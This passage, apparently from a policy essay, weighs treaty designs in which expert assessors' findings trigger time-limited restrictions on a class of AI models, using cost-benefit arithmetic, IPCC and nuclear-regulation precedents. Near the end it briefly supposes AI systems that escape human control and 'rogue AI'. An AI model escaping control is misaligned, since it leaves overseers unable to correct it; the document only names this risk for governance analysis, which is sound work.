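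Removing an error would take almost as long as introducing it. If new tests disproved the finding soon after the rule took effect in month 16, states would repeal the rule at their meeting in month 22, and the repeal would take effect in month 28, after companies had followed a mistaken rule for a year. A clause that suspended the rule as soon as the assessors withdrew their finding would shorten that period.

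#### A restriction that starts by itself

Under the third design, the restriction takes effect unless its opponents gather enough votes to stop it, as with the last cut in CFCs under the original Montreal Protocol. Delay no longer helps the opponents, so they would try to influence the assessors instead. The difference between "medium" and "low" confidence would be worth a great deal of money, and companies and governments would fight over the rating as hard as delegates in Berlin fought over income groups. The assessors would need protection from both, including fixed terms and a published method for choosing the confidence level.

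A dissatisfied state could leave the agreement, but not in time to avoid the first restriction. With Finke's notice period of four months, a government that gave notice on the day of the report would remain a party for about 120 days, and the restriction would end after 104. If the restriction were renewed even once, it would outlast the notice period, so a renewal would be the real test of whether the major powers accepted the system.

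The time limit reduces the harm a mistake can do. Other institutes could repeat the tests during the first 60 days, leaving states a month to decide on renewal. The restriction would not affect models that people have already downloaded, since developers cannot recall those. If most models in the class were already public, the restriction would cost companies money and protect few power stations, and governments would do better to spend the 90 days warning grid operators.

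The assessors could also wrongly report that the class had not crossed the level. A decision link then offers no protection and may encourage false confidence. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. States should therefore keep the right to act without a finding.

This design would also need the conditions that earlier decision links relied on, including a shared aim and acceptable substitutes. A narrow danger, such as attacks on electricity networks, comes closer to meeting these conditions than advanced AI in general, because no government wants outsiders to be able to cut off its electricity.

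### When a warning justifies a restriction

A simple rule for deciding whether to act compares expected benefit with cost. States should act when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of a harm that the restriction would prevent, L is the loss if that harm occurs, and C is the cost of the restriction.

All the numbers are illustrative. The assessors think there is a 60 per cent chance that the models have crossed the danger level. If they have, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that in any 90 days someone will use one to cause a major blackout that the restriction would have prevented. Multiplying the two gives p = 0.6 per cent. The blackout would cause $100 billion of damage and 10,000 deaths. If a government values each life saved at $10 million, the deaths add $100 billion, so L is $200 billion. The expected benefit is therefore $1.2 billion. If restricting the models for 90 days costs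 $0.8 billion in lost sales and delayed services, the government should act.

Small changes reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | p | L | p × L | C | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | $200 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.8 billion | Yes |
| The chance that the finding is right is 30%, not 60% | 0.3% | $200 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | No |
| The government values a life at $2 million, not $10 million | 0.6% | $120 billion | $0.72 billion | $0.8 billion | No |
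| The restriction costs twice as much | 0.6% | $200 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion | No |

Assessors can help settle a disagreement about the second row by repeating the tests, examining why the third institute got a lower result and revising the 60 per cent figure. Economists can improve the estimate of the restriction's cost in much the same way. But no test will show whether a life should count as $2 million or $10 million, so two governments could accept every finding in the report and still reach opposite decisions.

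The IPCC faced this problem in 1995. A chapter of its second assessment drew on studies that valued a death in a rich country at ten or more times a death in a poor one, because people in rich countries could pay more to avoid risks. Developing countries objected strongly. The summary that governments approved said there was no consensus on how to value lives or add them up across countries. The economists had used a common method, but choosing it was a moral decision, and their expertise gave them no special authority to make that decision for everybody.

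Putting a price on lives is only one of the value judgements involved. Finke notes that a government and an expert council might weigh mass unemployment against the risk of rogue AI differently, and that governments as a group might be more or less cautious than the council. A cautious government may also consider a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, because it could recover from the smaller loss much more easily. If it counted catastrophic losses double, it would act in all four rows of the table.

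Costs and benefits also fall on different countries. Suppose one country's companies bear $0.6 billion of the restriction's cost, while the country faces only a tenth of the expected loss. It would pay $0.6 billion for a benefit of $0.12 billion, so it would vote no, even though the world would gain $0.4 billion. The other countries would gain $1.08 billion at a cost of $0.2 billion, so they could pay the first country $0.5 billion and everyone would be better off. The ozone treaty's fund for developing countries worked on a similar principle, but voters in poorer countries would probably object to compensating some of the world's richest companies.

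By the same numbers, if the finding is as likely to be right as the assessors think, each 90 days without a restriction carries an expected loss of $1.2 billion. The expected loss is about $6.4 billion over the 16 months that the yearly review needs, compared with about $0.2 billion over the 14 days that the decision link needs. If the finding is wrong, the review's rule wastes about $3.2 billion in a year and the 90-day restriction wastes $0.8 billion. The comparison somewhat favors the faster design, because it assumes that an automatic restriction costs no more per day than a rule that governments have had time to adjust.

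States can keep the value judgement for themselves by making it in advance. Acting is just worth the cost when the probability equals C divided by L, which is 0.4 per cent in the first row. States could negotiate that figure when they write the agreement, and the assessors would then report only whether the probability was above or below it. Scholefield and colleagues cite a precedent from nuclear regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and engineers estimate whether a given design meets it.

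This works only if assessors can estimate a probability near the chosen figure. Reactor engineers have decades of data on pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems that escape human control. The difficulty grows with the size of the possible loss. If L were $200 trillion, less than two years of the world's economic output, the same restriction would be worthwhile at a probability of four in a million. No existing test of an AI model can distinguish that probability from zero. For such dangers, states would have to decide who carries the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal that developers provide positive evidence that their systems are safe, although its supporters concede that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions.
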